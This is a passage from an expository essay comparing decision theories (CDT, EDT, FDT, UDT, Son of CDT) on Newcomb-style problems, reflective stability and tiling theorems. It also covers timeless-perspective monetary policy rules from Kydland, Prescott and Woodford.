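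(Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who notices her own desire to smoke already has the relevant evidence, and that smoking then tells her nothing more. On that view, EDT would also recommend smoking.)

Causal and logical dependence differ in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, where both players run the same source code. MacDermott and colleagues point out that "changing my policy" could have a physical or a logical meaning. The physical meaning is changing the result of compiling the code on this machine, which doesn't affect the other machine. The logical meaning is changing how the code compiles everywhere, which affects both. Updateless CDT uses the physical meaning and defects, so with the twins' prizes from earlier, each player gets $1,000. FDT uses the logical meaning and cooperates, so each player gets $1,000,000. Neither player has observed anything about the other's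 choice, so using beliefs from an earlier date would make no difference.

The naive and resolute choosers in the desert differ only in whether their plans bind them, and a driver who foresees what they will do can tell them apart.

Following an earlier plan can also lead to a different choice from using earlier beliefs. Suppose the fruit grower makes an arithmetic mistake in the morning, concludes that the arrangement would lose her money, and plans to refuse. By evening she has found the mistake. If she is strictly resolute, she sticks to her plan and refuses. If she follows UDT 1.1, she recalculates with her morning probabilities, finds that paying was worth $300 on average, and pays. (This assumes that correcting a sum doesn't count as an observation.) A less strict resolute chooser might give up a plan based on a mistake, but she would then need a way to tell a mistake in her plan from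 a change in her circumstances.

### How others have divided the theories

No standard classification exists, and three that try to cover most of these theories divide them differently.

A 2019 LessWrong comparison classifies decision theories along three dimensions: what the agent searches through (acts, policies or whole algorithms), whether she conditions on her observation, and what kind of dependence she considers. It classifies UDT 1.0 together with the version of FDT that compares acts. The dimensions don't include the intervention date, so a causal agent would look much the same before and after she rewrites herself, except for her beliefs.

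Demski, commenting on that comparison, warned that "causal", "evidential" and "logical" are names for clusters of theories that people can make precise in different ways. He finds it more natural to ask two questions, whether the agent reasons causally or evidentially and whether she is uncertain about logical facts. FDT is then roughly causal and logical, while the theory Dai had in mind is evidential and logical, a combination that has no category of its own in a single three-way choice. Demski also wouldn't treat reflective consistency as a further dimension, because whether an agent would want to rewrite her rule follows from how the rule works and can't be set separately.

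MacDermott and colleagues use only two dimensions, dependence and updatelessness, which give six theories. They compare these theories on three problems. In their transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts a million in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing the million there. The second column below shows what an agent following each theory does when it sees the million.

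| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

FDT in effect combines updatelessness with a logical notion of causality. The transparent boxes show the effect of updatelessness, because FDT and its updateful version disagree there despite using the same notion of causality. If the predictor is 99% reliable, an agent who takes only the second box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty averages $990,010, while one who always takes both averages $11,000. FDT and updateless CDT disagree about the twins, and since both are updateless, that case shows the effect of logical causality.

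FDT and updateless EDT agree about all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues think the two theories disagree only about cases such as the smoking lesion, whose description philosophers dispute. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It also has a practical advantage, because an evidential agent could estimate the probabilities she needs by watching similar agents in the same situation. A causal agent would need an experiment that randomly assigns acts to those agents in a way the predictor doesn't foresee, and an updateless CDT agent would need one that assigns whole decision rules. Nobody knows what experiment an FDT agent could use to learn how the world depends on a logical fact.

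Their updateless category combines three changes. The agent stops conditioning on her observations, chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and intervenes at an earlier point. They argue that she has to make the first two changes to act as she would have committed herself to act, and this is right for the transparent boxes. They also say that choosing a rule while still conditioning hardly ever differs from choosing an act, but ordinary Newcomb's problem is a counterexample for causal agents, as the comparison between CDT and updateless CDT showed. The category also has no separate place for UDT 1.0, which is updateless but compares acts.

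MacDermott and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody had previously proposed an updateful version of FDT. TDT looks like an earlier example, because the 2019 comparison gives it a formula that conditions on the observation and supposes a logical output, as an updateful FDT should. But updateful FDT takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker as exactly equivalent to taking only one. On their view, then, updateful FDT would not pay the driver. If Yudkowsky was right that TDT does pay, the two theories are not the same.

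A more recent LessWrong essay considers three questions: how an agent should score a gamble, what she should suppose when considering an option, and how her choices at different times should fit together. It treats updatelessness as one answer to the third question, alongside resolute choice. Unlike the other two schemes, it doesn't take expected utility for granted. It also argues that the three questions can't be answered independently, because theorems about rational choice rule out some combinations of answers.

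### How the answers restrict one another

The five dimensions also restrict one another. An agent who uses evidential or logical dependence has no intervention date to choose. If she compares policies by her present beliefs and conditions on her observation, a policy's instructions for observations she didn't make usually don't affect the result, so she might as well compare acts. If she follows UDT 1.1 with a fixed prior and makes no mistakes, she doesn't need to bind herself to a plan, because she will reach the same policy whenever she recalculates, unless there are ties.

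Whether free information can harm an agent depends on both her belief date and the kind of dependence she uses. Suppose the agent may wear a blindfold in front of the transparent boxes, and the predictor takes into account whether she wears it. An EDT agent who can see the million takes both boxes and averages $11,000. With the blindfold on, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes one box and averages $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to see. The blindfold is worth nothing to a CDT agent, who takes both boxes anyway. An FDT agent takes one box with or without it, but being able to see is worth $10 to her on average, because she can take the $1,000 on the rare occasions when the second box is empty.

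Specifying all five dimensions doesn't settle what an agent should do if we also question expected utility. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if a coin lands heads and offers $250 if it lands tails, and the agent chooses her policy before the toss. By expected utility, paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $250 = $75. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory that allows agents to give less weight to uncertain gains. One such agent starts from the worst outcome, −$100, and adds the possible improvement of $350 multiplied by the square of its probability. For her, paying is worth −$100 + 0.25 × $350 = −$12.50, so she refuses. She evaluates the policy from the same date, and with the same probabilities, as an agent who pays.

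## Which rules an agent would keep if it could rewrite itself

One way to choose among these rules is to ask whether an agent who followed one would keep it if she could replace it. *Timeless Decision Theory* calls a rule reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. An agent who can't change her rule still fails this test if she thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets being someone who will take both boxes.

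### When a good plan comes from an unwanted rule

Dynamic consistency requires an agent's later choices to carry out the plan that seemed best earlier. An agent who expects to abandon her best plan also fails reflective consistency, because she wishes her later rule would choose differently. But an agent can carry out all her plans and still want another rule. *Timeless Decision Theory* shows this with the Alphabetical Box problem. Box A is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to choose by alphabetical order. Otherwise it is empty. Box B contains $2,000.

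An agent who maximizes expected utility expects box A to be empty, because the predictor can foresee how she will decide. In the afternoon she takes box B, as she planned that morning. Yet she would be $998,000 richer if she chose alphabetically, and she would gladly rewrite herself to do so for one afternoon. Working out that A pays more and taking it for that reason wouldn't help, because the predictor rewards only people who don't calculate.

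Newcomb's problem is harder to classify. Before the forecast, a CDT agent's best plan is to take one box, but afterwards she takes both, which looks like a failure of dynamic consistency. Causal theorists can reply that her preferences never reversed, since she always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and wants to commit early only because doing so also influences the predictor. The same work compares her to a player in a game from McClennen, in which Row moves first and Column second. The entries give Row's payoff and then Column's, and the move names are added here for readability.

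| | Column shares | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row guards | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by grabbing, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and guards, so each gets 2. If Column could visibly bind himself to sharing by giving up 0.2, Row would trust him and he would end up with 2.8. He would do this to influence Row, even though he doesn't expect his ranking of the outcomes to change. A CDT agent wants to influence the predictor in the same way. One can dispute whether she is dynamically inconsistent, but she would prefer another rule either way.

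A CDT agent would keep CDT, and so pass the test, if she valued causal reasoning for its own sake at more than $979,000, her average gain from committing to one box. *Timeless Decision Theory* calls her consistency trivial because it comes from attachment to the rule itself and not from the results of following it. A bad rule can also pass because of how the options are worded. An agent who always chooses the option that comes first alphabetically will keep her rule if the options are "Keep my rule" and "Replace my rule".

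### Why a moving date is unstable

CDT fails the test in Newcomb's problem because its intervention date moves forward as time passes. At 7:00, the agent can foresee that by 10:00 she will treat a 9:00 forecast as fixed. By her 7:00 standard, that would cost her $979,000. She doesn't expect to learn anything about the box in the meantime. She wants to replace her rule because she disagrees with how she will later evaluate the same options.

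EDT has no intervention date, but its belief date moves, which is enough to make it unstable. Soares and Fallenstein describe a trading program that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly learns whether there is a scandal. He demands $100 million if either there is no scandal and he expects the program to pay, or there is a scandal and he expects it to refuse. Otherwise he sends nothing. His message explains this procedure but doesn't reveal whether there is a scandal.

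Once the message arrives, paying would prove that there is no scandal, and refusing would prove that there is one. An EDT program therefore calculates that it will lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. It pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

Before any message arrives, the same program evaluates the two policies differently. Its policy tells it nothing about whether there is a scandal, so the expected losses are

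paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million;

refusing: 0.996 × $0 + 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

If it could rewrite itself in time, it would spend up to $99.6 million to make sure that it refused.

### Would Son of CDT change again?

These failures might suggest the following argument for timeless rules. If a rule is rational, an agent who uses it to choose among rules should choose that same rule. Only timeless rules meet this condition, so a rational agent should use one.

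CDT and EDT show that an agent won't always keep a timeless rule. Neither mentions a particular date, yet an agent who follows either can want to replace it. But the argument depends on the claim that agents would keep only timeless rules. To test that claim, we have to look for a timeful rule that its followers would keep.

Son of CDT appears to be a rule that an agent would keep. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the moment when a CDT agent first wrote the code stays special for every later agent that the successor creates. To see why, suppose that the agent rewrote herself at 7:00 and can do so again at 8:00. She can keep 7:00 as the special moment or change it to 8:00 or 4:00. At 10:00 she will face Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who examined her at either 5:00 or 7:30 and foresaw any later rewriting. The table compares each change with keeping 7:00, using the beliefs and causal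 influence she had at 7:00.

| Change considered at 8:00 | Examined at 5:00 | Examined at 7:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the date forward to 8:00 | No difference | $979,000 worse |
| Move the date back to 4:00 | $1,000 worse | No difference |

Moving the date later would make her take both boxes from the 7:30 predictor, who would usually foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. Moving it earlier would make her leave $1,000 behind because of a forecast she couldn't affect at 7:00. Replacing her rule with UDT would have the same disadvantage.

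The CDT agent's successor already follows the policy that scores best by her 7:00 standard, so no replacement would score better. New information doesn't change this, because the policy already specifies how to respond to it. The original agent wanted to rewrite herself because she expected her standard to change. Her successor expects to keep the same standard permanently, so she has no such reason.

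The second premise of the argument is therefore false. Reflective consistency counts against a date that moves with the clock, but not against a fixed date, and it doesn't determine which date to fix. An agent who rewrote herself at 4:00 would be just as stable as one who did so at 7:00. The two would disagree about the five-o'clock predictor, and neither would have a reason to adopt the other's rule.

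A stable rule can also preserve a weakness indefinitely. Suppose that another agent examined the CDT agent's original code at 5:00, foresaw what successor she would write, and resolved to reject any offer below $9.99 when they split $10. At 7:00, she regards this demand as already fixed. A successor that refused to meet it would lose a cent and gain nothing, so she writes one that offers $9.99 and keeps the cent. All later versions do the same. She might do better if she could hide her successor's origins, because the demand works only if the other agent knows he is dealing with a descendant of the original code. But her current rule gives her no reason to adopt one that treats his demand as depending on her willingness to meet it.

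### Why the test needs fair problems

The Alphabetical Box causes trouble for any agent who calculates expected utilities, and we can construct a similar problem for any rule R, including CDT, UDT and Son of CDT. Suppose somebody examines agents at noon and gives $1,000,000 to everyone who doesn't follow R. An agent who follows R and hears about this in the morning will want to switch to another rule, provided she cares enough about the money. Unless we restrict the problems, making good decisions wouldn't be enough for any rule to pass.

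*Timeless Decision Theory* makes the point with an imaginary "Q-theory" and a predictor who hates its followers. He leaves the opaque box empty for Q-theorists and fills it for everyone else, regardless of what any of them will choose. All agents then have reason to take both boxes, and we can't judge from the Q-theorists' poverty whether they decide well.

Even without such hatred, an agent can do worse than others without having a bad rule. The same work gives the example of a variant of the smoking lesion problem, in which a woman with a harmful gene will usually do worse than people without it, whatever she decides. She may wish she had different genes, but she has no reason to wish for a different decision rule.

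The proposed restriction is that everyone who makes the same decision must receive the same payoff, whatever reasoning led to it. Demski and colleagues give the example of a program that is punished for walking east, which is fair because it could walk another way, whereas punishing it for being written in C++ instead of Python is unfair. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, since someone who takes one box merely because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet will usually find the million, just as an evidential theorist will.

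Causal theorists may accept all this and still deny that one-boxing is rational. Gibbard and Harper say that when somebody predicts behaviour well and pays for predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded." If a rich eccentric offered a million dollars to anyone who could make herself believe that the sky is green, acquiring the belief might be sensible, but the belief would still be false. Likewise, a CDT agent's willingness to replace her rule doesn't show that two-boxing is irrational.

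Yudkowsky and Soares have two answers. First, if we already know that a theory gives bad advice elsewhere, as with one that recommends whichever option comes first in the alphabet, we can explain an isolated success by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. But the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational, so calling it irrational can't settle the dispute. Second, the predictor responds to what the agent will do, not to how she decides. Even if she can't choose which procedure she follows, it is much less plausible that she can't choose what she does.

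The second answer explains why Newcomb's problem differs from the Alphabetical Box, but a causal theorist can still reject the first premise of the self-recommendation argument, that a rational rule always recommends itself in fair problems. She can agree that the predictor pays for actions and maintain that the action he pays for is a mistake once the box is closed. *Timeless Decision Theory* already accepts that a rational agent may replace her rule in unfair problems, and that refusing to do so would count against her when enough is at stake. The disagreement is about whether a rule can also be excused for failing to recommend itself in Newcomb's problem.

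Whether a rule is stable also depends on which problems we count as fair. Suppose we count a problem as fair only if its payoffs depend solely on what the agent's acts cause. In such problems, CDT gives her no reason to rewrite herself if she makes finitely many choices, updates by Bayes' rule and keeps the same tastes. If we also allow payoffs to depend on predictions of her acts, CDT can give her a reason to rewrite herself.

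### A proof for UDT 1.1

Yudkowsky wrote in *Timeless Decision Theory* that he had never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utility of abstract decision rules. Demski and colleagues later supplied one for simple kinds of rewriting. They say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if the first doesn't prefer to modify the second. Properties of an agent "tile" if each stage of the agent trusts the later stages to keep them.

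Earlier work on tiling mostly studied agents that had to prove that their actions met some criterion. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to this approach because it severely limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are sound. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that any agent would tile. Demski and colleagues know of no earlier published tiling theorem for UDT, and they describe their own results as mathematical sketches.

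In this model, a policy is a table that lists one action for each observation. Some actions are self-modifying, which means that they force particular entries elsewhere in the table. Every self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but forces no other entries. For example, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also pretend to.

A policy's effective version comes from replacing each self-modifying action with its double and writing into the table the entries that the action would have forced, repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain. For example, the policy "at 7:00, rewire myself to take one box; at 10:00, take both boxes" has the effective version "at 7:00, pretend to rewire myself; at 10:00, take one box." An observer would see the same behaviour from both. Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always finishes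 and gives a single answer, which rules out endless loops of rewriting.

Let eff(π) be the effective version of policy π. The fairness assumption, which they call Policy Fairness, is

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E_p(u | π\* = π₁) = E_p(u | π\* = π₂).

Two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour must therefore have the same expected utility. E_p uses the agent's own probabilities, so the condition depends on what she expects. If she wrongly believed that someone would punish agents who hadn't rewritten themselves, the condition would fail and she might rewrite herself needlessly.

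The proof that UDT 1.1 gives no strict preference for rewriting takes four steps:

1. Let π_m be any policy that contains a self-modifying action.
2. Its effective version, eff(π_m), contains none. Applying the procedure again changes nothing, so eff(eff(π_m)) = eff(π_m).
3. The policies π_m and eff(π_m) therefore have the same effective version. By Policy Fairness, E_p(u | π\* = π_m) = E_p(u | π\* = eff(π_m)).
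4. For every policy that involves rewriting, there is thus one without rewriting that is just as good. No policy that involves rewriting can be strictly better than all the others.

The theorem allows the agent to be indifferent. She might rewrite herself without changing her behaviour, or break a tie in favour of a different, equally good policy.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation chooses the whole policy, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. They want a theorem that respects what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, which is that an agent should be able to trust a later self by reasoning about how that self makes decisions, without predicting exactly what it will do. UDT 1.0 allows this because the agent may be unsure about its other choices.

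### What UDT 1.0 needs in addition

An agent that uses UDT 1.0 can have a good reason to rewrite itself. In the problem with the red and green buttons, the agent pressed red twice and earned only $5 because it expected its other press to be red. Suppose the agent could also press green on the first try and rewire itself to press green again on the second. This option is worth $10, so the agent rewires itself.

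The second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action in it also looks at least as good as her actual choice when she considers that action separately. The button case violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but green looks worse than red on each try.

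This assumption and Policy Fairness together imply that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose she did strictly prefer one after observation o. Her actual policy, π\*, would then include that action. Policy Fairness implies that eff(π\*) is just as good overall as π\*. Policy Coordination then implies that the action eff(π\*) assigns to o looks at least as good as the self-modifying one. Since eff(π\*) contains no self-modifying actions, this contradicts her strict preference.

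The weakness is that the theorem depends mostly on Policy Coordination, the assumption that the agent never falls into a coordination trap. She trusts her other choices because of this assumption, which Demski and colleagues admit is bold and which they can't justify. The theorem doesn't explain how knowing her own decision procedure could give her grounds for trust.

### Trusting a decision she cannot foresee

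In the third theorem, the agent is certain that she follows UDT 1.0 but needn't know which actions it will recommend. To allow for this uncertainty, Demski and colleagues make stronger assumptions. A self-modifying action may change only one entry in the policy, and that entry must concern a different observation. The action also can't install another self-modifying action.

Let m be a self-modifying action that the agent is considering now, and let m̂ be its harmless double. Suppose that m would force action f after some other observation. The proof starts from the expected utility of m and compares it with other expected utilities, all calculated from the same prior:

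the value of m

= the value of doing m̂ now and f later

≤ the value of doing f later and the best non-self-modifying action now

≤ the value of the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later

≤ the value of the best action now, if the later action is "whatever belongs to the best pair"

= the value of the best action now, if the later action is "whatever UDT 1.0 recommends then"

= the value of the best action now.

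(From the second line onwards, the present action is never a self-modifying one. "Later" just means after the other observation, since the formalism has no clock.)

The first equality is a finer version of the fairness assumption, in which forcing f is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it when the agent was going to do f anyway. The next two steps hold because a maximum can't be smaller than any of the values it ranges over. The step after that uses Faith in Joint Argmax, the assumption that the agent expects to do at least as well when she knows the later action only by its description as she would if she could name it. Under Action Coordination, she is certain that the action UDT 1.0 recommends for the other observation also belongs to the best pair. The final equality holds because she knows that she follows UDT 1.0, so adding this fact to the calculation changes nothing. The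 value of m therefore can't exceed that of the best non-self-modifying action, so she doesn't strictly prefer to rewrite herself.

Faith in Joint Argmax is a very strong assumption. In the button example, suppose the agent is certain it will apply its rule correctly on the second try, but is only 80% sure that the calculation will recommend green. Pressing green on the first try is then worth 0.8 × $10 = $8. If the agent could also force itself to press green on the second try, the two presses would be worth $10, so it would pay up to $2 for the change. It would pay because it hasn't finished the calculation, even though it doesn't expect its later self to use a bad rule.

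The assumption excludes this case by requiring the agent to value the unfinished calculation at $10 or more. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean Principle.

They also count the severe limits on rewriting as a weakness, though they think it should be possible to relax these considerably. They expect some limits to remain for agents who learn from experience, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to herself in a finite time. The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities, since she reasons about expected utilities that she will calculate. A framework for such self-reference exists, but computing with it isn't feasible.

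### Does stability require complete updatelessness?

The theorems don't show that UDT is the only stable rule. In the proof for UDT 1.1, p can be any fixed probability function, even one that never described anyone's beliefs. The proof also doesn't depend on how the agent supposes that she has a policy, so we can replace E_p(u | π\* = π) with E_7(u | do_7(π)), the standard that Son of CDT uses if she rewrote herself at 7:00. If two policies with the same effective version always have the same value by this standard, the same four steps show that Son of CDT doesn't strictly prefer to rewrite herself.

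The proof therefore applies to any agent who ranks whole policies by one unchanging standard that is fair in this sense. It doesn't cover an ordinary CDT agent, because her standard at 10:00 differs from her standard at 7:00.

A stronger claim is that an expected utility maximizer can guarantee her own stability only by being completely updateless. She would have to settle her whole future policy by her current prior and keep that prior forever. Son of CDT meets this condition even though she has updated on everything she learned before 7:00, because from 7:00 onwards she evaluates policies by the same beliefs. Her prior is the set of beliefs she had when she fixed her rule. The claim thus supports fixing a belief date, but it doesn't require that date to come before all of the agent's observations.

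Whether an agent would change her rule depends on which problems she might face. The grower who decides about nets can update on every radio report without wanting to change her rule. An agent needs to keep her old beliefs only for problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, where updating would make her depart from the best policy.

Keeping the same prior forever also isn't enough to stop a causal agent from wanting to rewrite herself. In Newcomb's problem, earlier beliefs make no difference if she still treats the forecast as settled when she reaches the boxes, so she has to keep the intervention date fixed as well. An evidential agent has no intervention date, but she may still want to rewrite herself if, like the agent at the buttons, she compares single actions.

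## How monetary economics removed the starting date from a policy rule

A rule with a fixed date can be stable even though the date is arbitrary. Economists who study central banks faced a similar problem. A bank's best plan depends on the year the bank makes it, and the bank would choose a different plan if it started again later. One proposed solution is a rule that has the same form whichever year the bank starts.

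### A public that foresees policy

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain but would protect the houses if they were there. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the houses would be worth $10 million to their owners, levees would cost $30 million, and a flood without levees would do $50 million of damage. Once the houses are there, it makes sense to build the levees. People foresee this and build, which leaves society $20 million worse off. If they had been sure the government would refuse to build levees, they wouldn't have built the houses, and society would have avoided that loss.

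Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is best given the earlier decisions and given that the government will make later ones in the same way. The sophisticated chooser in the desert also reasons like this. A consistent policy is usually worse than the best plan, so consistency in this sense differs from dynamic consistency.

They show why with a two-period example. People act in the first period after forecasting what the government will do in the second. When the government decides, it takes their action as given, so it leaves out the effect its decision had on that action through the forecast. The consistent policy is therefore optimal only if that effect is zero or makes no difference to society's objective. A government can't ignore such effects because people respond to what they expect it to do, whereas someone deciding whether to net fruit trees can, because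 hail doesn't respond to nets.

The government in this argument wants what its citizens want. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on greedy rulers or conflicting interests.

### Three conditions for a central bank

Woodford (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, sets out the standard model for central banks. Let p(t) be inflation in period t, and let x(t) be the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its natural level. In the simplest case, the bank wants both to be zero and minimizes the expected value of

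Σ β^t × [p(t)² + w × x(t)²],

where w is the weight on the output gap and β, which is slightly below 1, discounts later losses. The bank can't choose the two freely, because

p(t) = k × x(t) + β × E[p(t+1)] + s(t).

Here k is a positive number that measures how strongly extra output pushes up prices, E[p(t+1)] is the inflation the public expects next period, and s(t) is a shock, such as a sudden rise in firms' costs. Expected inflation matters because firms that can change their prices only occasionally will charge more now if they expect other prices to rise.

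Suppose the bank considers raising inflation in period t by a small amount h. This lets the output gap rise by h/k, so the loss in that period changes in proportion to

p(t) + (w/k) × x(t).

But if the public foresaw the extra inflation, then in period t−1 it expected inflation in period t to be higher by h. To keep inflation in period t−1 the same, output in that period had to be lower by βh/k, which adds −(w/k) × x(t−1) to the total. (The β disappears because losses in period t count β times as much as those in period t−1.) Under the best plan, no small change can reduce losses, so the total must be zero.

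Under discretion, the bank decides afresh each period and takes earlier expectations as given, so it leaves out the last term. A bank that commits at date 0 leaves the term out only at date 0, because it can no longer affect the expectations people held before then. Woodford's rule includes the term at every date.

| Procedure | Condition at date 0 | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | p(0) = −(w/k) × x(0) | p(t) = −(w/k) × x(t) |
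| Commitment made at date 0 | p(0) = −(w/k) × x(0) | p(t) = −(w/k) × (x(t) − x(t−1)) |
| Woodford's timeless perspective | p(0) = −(w/k) × (x(0) − x(−1)) | p(t) = −(w/k) × (x(t) − x(t−1)) |

### The years after one shock

In this example, w and k are both 0.5, and β is 1, so there is no discounting. The economy starts with no inflation and no output gap. In year 0, a shock adds 6 percentage points to inflation, and nobody expects further shocks.

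| Year | Inflation, discretion | Output gap, discretion | Inflation, commitment | Output gap, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −4 | 3 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Total loss, all years | 24 | | 18 | |

Under discretion, the bank has no reason to depress the economy in year 1, when the shock is over. Under commitment, it keeps the economy slightly depressed for several years, and prices gradually fall back to where they started. The public expects this, so firms raise their prices less in year 0. With other parameter values, Woodford (1999), in *How Should Monetary Policy Be Conducted in an Era of Price Stability?*, found expected losses of 0.65 under commitment and 0.84 under discretion.

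Woodford's rule gives the same path as the commitment here, because the output gap was zero before the shock. The two differ if the bank may start again in year 1. A new optimal plan would set inflation and the output gap to zero immediately, since there is no new shock and last year's expectations have already had their effect, avoiding the remaining loss of 4.5. If the restart surprised the public, the total loss would be only 13.5. If the public had foreseen the restart, it wouldn't have expected prices to fall, and the loss would be 24, the same as under discretion. Under Woodford's rule, a bank that reconsiders in year 1 looks at last year's gap of −3 and chooses −1.5, as planned.

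The bank is tempted to restart its plan even when there are no shocks. Suppose it would like output to be 2% above its natural level. Under discretion, inflation is then 2% every year and output is no higher, since everybody expects the inflation. The best plan made at date 0 has inflation of 1% in the first year, 0.5% in the next, then 0.25%, and so on towards zero. The bank takes advantage of expectations it can no longer affect, while promising not to do so again. If it made a new plan in year 2, inflation would go back up to 1%. Under Woodford's rule, starting from a zero output gap, inflation is zero from the first year onwards.

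### Why a bank would need to start again

Woodford objects to having a central bank promise never to restart its plan, because economists keep revising their models and it would be absurd to hold the bank forever to a plan based on a model it no longer believes. But if the bank may make a new optimal plan whenever its model changes, it can use any small revision as an excuse for another burst of inflation. People would learn to expect this, and the commitment would amount to discretion.

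His solution is for the bank to revise its rule when its model changes, but to choose each new rule as if it were choosing at some indeterminate time in the past. The bank then considers how the policy would have affected expectations before today. An insignificant change to the model leaves the policy unchanged, so the bank gains nothing by announcing one. *What Is the Proper Perspective for Monetary Policy Optimality?* calls the ordinary commitment plan "strategically incoherent", because the reasoning that led the bank to choose it would lead the bank to abandon it in the next period.

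We can see where the starting date was hidden by writing the conditions in terms of the price level. Let P(t) be the logarithm of the price level in percent, so that inflation is P(t) − P(t−1). Every procedure in which the bank keeps its commitment then holds

P(t) + (w/k) × x(t)

constant. In the example w/k is 1, so this is just the price level plus the output gap. The planner at date 0 sets the constant to the price level just before date 0, and after the shock brings prices back to it. A planner who restarts in year 1 uses the price level at the end of year 0 instead, and so accepts the 3% rise for good. Under Woodford's rule, the bank carries over whatever value the sum had last year.

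This removes the starting date's special status from the rule, but the date of adoption can still affect what happens because the rule starts from the conditions it inherits. Suppose a bank used discretion in year 0, when prices rose by 4% and the output gap was −4. If it adopts Woodford's rule in year 1, it inherits a sum of zero and has to bring prices back down. If it waits until year 2, the gap has closed, it inherits a sum of 4, and prices stay where they are. *Precommitment, the Timeless Perspective, and Policymaking from Behind a Veil of Uncertainty* (2001) shows that more than one policy can count as timelessly optimal, so removing the date doesn't by itself select a single policy.

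### Which dates the bank uses

In year 3, a bank that committed itself at date 0 acts as though its policy could still influence the expectations of years 0 to 2, but not those of earlier years. Its intervention date is fixed, like Son of CDT's. Under Woodford's rule, the bank always acts as though it could influence last year's expectations, even in the first year it uses the rule.

The role of the belief date is less obvious. Suppose that a shock had a probability of 10% last year and has now happened. A policy of allowing extra inflation after this shock raised last year's expected inflation by only a tenth of that amount. If the bank used the shock's present probability of 1, it would weigh the full benefit of the extra inflation against only a tenth of the harm to last year's trade-off, and it would allow too much inflation. It has to evaluate its response from before the shock, when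 the benefit also had a probability of 10%. The 10% then multiplies both the benefit and the harm, so it cancels. The bank is in effect using its earlier beliefs, but it doesn't have to remember them because no earlier probabilities appear in the formula. *Optimal Interest-Rate Rules* (Giannoni and Woodford, 2002) shows more generally that rules of this type are optimal however the random shocks are specified.

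A rule can depend on the past without privileging any date. Woodford's rule refers to no particular date in the bank's history, but two banks with the same forecasts and the same options will act differently under it if their output gaps last year were different. We can still call the rule timeless if we count what a bank knows about last year among its present beliefs.

### When discretion does better

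Adopting the rule can increase losses at first. If the bank uses discretion in year 0 and adopts Woodford's rule in year 1, it has to reduce both inflation and the output gap to −2, then −1, and so on. It behaves as though it had promised this a year earlier, but nobody expected it, so the policy didn't hold prices down in year 0. The loss from year 1 onwards is 8, compared with zero under discretion. Each later shock of the same size then causes a loss of 18 instead of 24, so the bank needs two more such shocks to make up for the initial loss.

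Sauer (2010), in *Discretion Rather Than Rules?*, studies this trade-off with parameter values common in the literature. When the economy starts with no output gap and no shock, the expected loss is about 7% lower under Woodford's rule than under discretion. But if last period's gap was 1.5% and the current shock is one percentage point, discretion produces the smaller loss. He concludes that for any timeless rule, some starting conditions are bad enough to make discretion preferable.

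Woodford claims only that his rule is best among policies under which inflation in the first period is already what the rule would require. A policy that takes advantage of the first period breaks this constraint, so it can do better without contradicting him. This is a fair reply to the charge that his result is wrong, but it gives a central bank in the middle of a recession only one reason to accept the constraint, which is that a bank that exempts itself this year would have the same reason to do so next year.

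One could avoid the dependence on starting conditions by judging rules by their average loss in the long run. Blake, in *A Timeless Perspective on Optimality in Forward-Looking Rational Expectations Models* (2001), found that by this measure Woodford's rule doesn't always beat discretion and that another timeless rule does better. Jensen and McCallum also favoured this alternative, which is

p(t) = −(w/k) × (x(t) − β × x(t−1)).

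The extra β remains because a long-run average weights losses in all periods equally. In the earlier derivation, β cancelled because the bank gave a loss in period t slightly less weight than one in period t−1. *Optimal Monetary Policy Rules from a Timeless Perspective* likewise finds that minimizing the average loss leads to these alternative rules.

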